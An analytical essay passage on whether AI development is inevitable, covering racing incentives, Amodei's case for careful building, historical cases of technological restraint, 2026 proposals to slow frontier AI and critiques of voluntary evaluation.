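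The belief that others will build can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose that two companies would each get 10 units of value if both held back, and 4 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 8 and the other would get 1. If a company thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, its expected value is 8 − 4*p* from racing and 10 − 9*p* from holding back, so racing is better once *p* is above 40%. Both companies would prefer that neither raced, but if an essay convinced each of them that the other was certain to race, both would race. Fisher and Severini make a similar point about AI, that believing it will transform society creates pressure to get there first.

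Trust would solve the problem in this example, but not if the reward for racing alone were 12. Each company would then do better by racing, whatever it expected the other to do, and only an enforceable agreement would stop them. People who disagree about whether AI companies can restrain themselves often disagree about which of these situations the companies are in.

### Amodei's case for building carefully

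In Amodei's version of the argument, a careful company can reduce the danger from its own models. He argues in his November 2026 essay that the size of the risk depends on how developers train a system, how well they can see what it is doing, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

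Amodei also thinks Anthropic can reduce the danger from other companies' AI, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says the effect is stronger when the careful company is ahead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

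Amodei wrote in his September essay that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. This is a reason for democratic countries not to give up AI collectively, but a weaker reason for Anthropic to exist. If Anthropic had never started, OpenAI and Google would still have been building AI in the United States. To justify Anthropic, Amodei has to rely on the claim that it makes the industry safer.

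He also addresses the worry about acceleration. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying dangerous models this way to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models are more capable, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, speeding up development in the early years did less harm than speeding it up in the next few will. But governments and the public could also have used extra time in the early years, since writing laws doesn't require a powerful model to experiment on.

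### When joining the race reduces the risk

A careful company that joins the race reduces the risk only if its better practices remove more risk than its acceleration adds. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it stays out. If it joins, it has a probability *q* of building the decisive system itself, with a risk of only 10%. Otherwise a rival builds it, perhaps more safely than it would have done without the careful company's example. Suppose also that each year of lost time adds 3 percentage points, because researchers have less time for safety work. Then

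risk if it joins = q × 10% + (1 − q) × rivals' risk + 3% × years lost

| | q | Rivals' risk | Years lost | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company stays out | – | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| It joins and rivals copy it a little | 30% | 18% | 1 | 18.6% |
| It joins and nobody copies it | 30% | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| It leads and rivals copy it more | 50% | 17% | 2 | 19.5% |
| It leads and speeds everyone up further | 50% | 17% | 3 | 22.5% |

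All these numbers are invented. They show how a company can be more careful than all its rivals, persuade them to improve, and still leave the world in more danger. They also show that leading can be worse than following even when both are better than staying out.

Amodei writes that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, and that the company has given up revenue and some of its lead for its mission. This record is evidence of good practice, but he would also need to estimate how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of Anthropic, which is much harder to observe. Some of the effect is indirect. For example, a rival may spend more because Anthropic has released something better. Anthropic also has a strong interest in a low estimate.

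### Technologies that people left alone

People have sometimes held back from technologies that looked possible and valuable. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases where somebody could have expected large gains but held back because of ethical concerns or harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials.

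Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles high in the atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts dates the proposal to 1974 and estimates that it could be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single rich country could probably afford it. Scientists mostly avoided the subject until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, the ozone chemist, argued for studying it. Opposition has since stopped even small experiments. Harvard researchers planned to release up to about two kilograms of chalk dust from a balloon. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups objected to a first flight that would only have tested the equipment. The Swedish Space Corporation cancelled the flight, and Harvard gave up the project in 2024.

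This restraint may be ending. In 2022 a small American company released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without seeking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. Another company, Stardust, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles.

Restraint can be a mistake, as the case of vaccine challenge trials shows. In these trials, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately expose them to the disease. They can get an answer within weeks from perhaps a hundred people, while an ordinary trial has to wait for some of its many thousands of participants to catch the disease by chance. Tens of thousands of people volunteered for challenge trials of Covid vaccines in 2020, but no company ran one before regulators approved the first vaccines that December. AI Impacts estimates that not using them led to between 100,000 and a million deaths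 and cost $1–10 trillion. It blames ethics boards, which have the same reason as drug regulators to fear a visible injury more than a delay. The estimate is uncertain, because researchers would have needed months to prepare a suitable strain of the virus, and factories would still have had to make the doses.

Neither case is much like AI. Cooling the planet would benefit everybody, including people who didn't pay for it, so no company loses customers by holding back. Drug companies all need an ethics board's permission, so a cautious company doesn't have to worry that a rival will go ahead without permission. An American AI company needs no such permission to train a model, and it can earn a great deal by being first. Governments also expect AI to help them win wars.

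Nuclear power is a somewhat closer comparison, because people restrained it after it had become a large industry. AI Impacts attributes this to political decisions, accidents that served as warnings, and local opposition that grew into national movements. Something similar may be starting with AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of American voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates.

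The list doesn't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts was looking for successes. Some entries it hasn't investigated may not be cases of restraint. For example, it lists the use of nuclear explosives in construction, but Project Plowshare, the US program to develop that use, ended partly for lack of customers. Still, three cases are enough to refute the claim that people always build whatever is possible and profitable.

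### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. This follows from the inevitability argument, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the change removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when companies have the least time for safety work and need it most.

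That summer, some companies did slow down alone. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI decided against releasing the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. The model had done worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal.

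The same month, Amodei called for pacing progress, though not halting it. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI too. This is some evidence for Amodei's claim that a leading company can get others to follow, although of the three, only Altman committed to any action.

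President Trump rejected the slowdown. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, but that doesn't slow development. Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals who agree to release products more slowly can look like a cartel. By November, lawyers were publishing advice on the problem, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

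Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more technical proposal on 22 November. He wants developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models can be, and to stay below it until they can monitor the models better. One possible measure is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the prediction error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities might appear around 0.68 to 0.70. Exame points out that this is difficult to turn into a rule, because companies use different data and can make a model more capable after its initial training without changing the score. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

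On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The difference suggests how long he thinks a company can wait on its own.

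Six weeks is a short time at the current speed of AI progress. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If the speed were exactly double, a year that loses six weeks would still bring 46 × 2 = 92 weeks of progress at the unassisted rate. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI similarly objects that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

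On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman write that it is essential to keep building smarter AI, but that people must also limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. They say that a further pause in September was a real competitive disadvantage, and that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. That preference implies that they think its development can be prevented.

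The American government could restrain these companies, so its refusal is a political decision that voters can change. In November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think too slowly. Trump can still veto a law, and to override him Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate, which Wiblin expects to be hard to get. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence.

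### Who should set the pace

Amodei's critics disagree about whether he is sincere. The political scientist Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes he is, and agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting companies decide how fast to develop it. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November.

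Karpf focuses on the evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it and the fines are large, but evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. If they earn far less than the company staff they work beside, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the company's backers pay them as much, they are not independent. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved its misleading accounts.

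This objection is strong against voluntary evaluation but weaker against the plan Amodei published ten weeks later, which calls for laws that would require embedded evaluators and let the government block unsafe models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of that plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. According to Common Dreams, he said that the company's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft that would restrict the government's power to block dangerous models. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will oppose strong laws, which should be easy to check because Amodei has promised to make the new proposals one of his top priorities.

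Karpf also writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulations change what is profitable. He is right that laws can change how companies build AI and what people use it for, but American laws alone could not determine what China builds.

### Claiming credit for the inevitable

Builders who say that a technology was coming anyway often also want credit for what it does. They can have some, if they apply the same rule to benefits and harms:

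difference made = what happens with the builder − what would have happened without

If someone else would have built a technology later, its builder has caused only the benefits and harms of having it sooner. Suppose a company finds a cure that saves 100,000 people a year, and a rival would have found it two years later. The company has saved 200,000 people, not everyone the cure will ever save. If the same company's methods also let criminals attack hospitals two years sooner, it has caused two extra years of attacks. A company that takes credit for the whole cure but dismisses the attacks because somebody else would have made them possible is applying the argument only to the harms.

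Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". This is consistent if the outcome is fixed and only its date can change. But they can then take credit only for the earlier date, and they are equally responsible for any harm it causes, such as leaving less time to prepare.

Amodei avoids the contradiction by treating the arrival of AI as nearly certain but the way people build it as open. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* even says that recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor, is not inevitable, though it could come soon. But Amodei can't treat acceleration as a minor side effect, because he values speed himself. He writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. By the same reasoning, it also matters if acceleration brings a dangerous system a few years earlier,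 before anyone knows how to control it.
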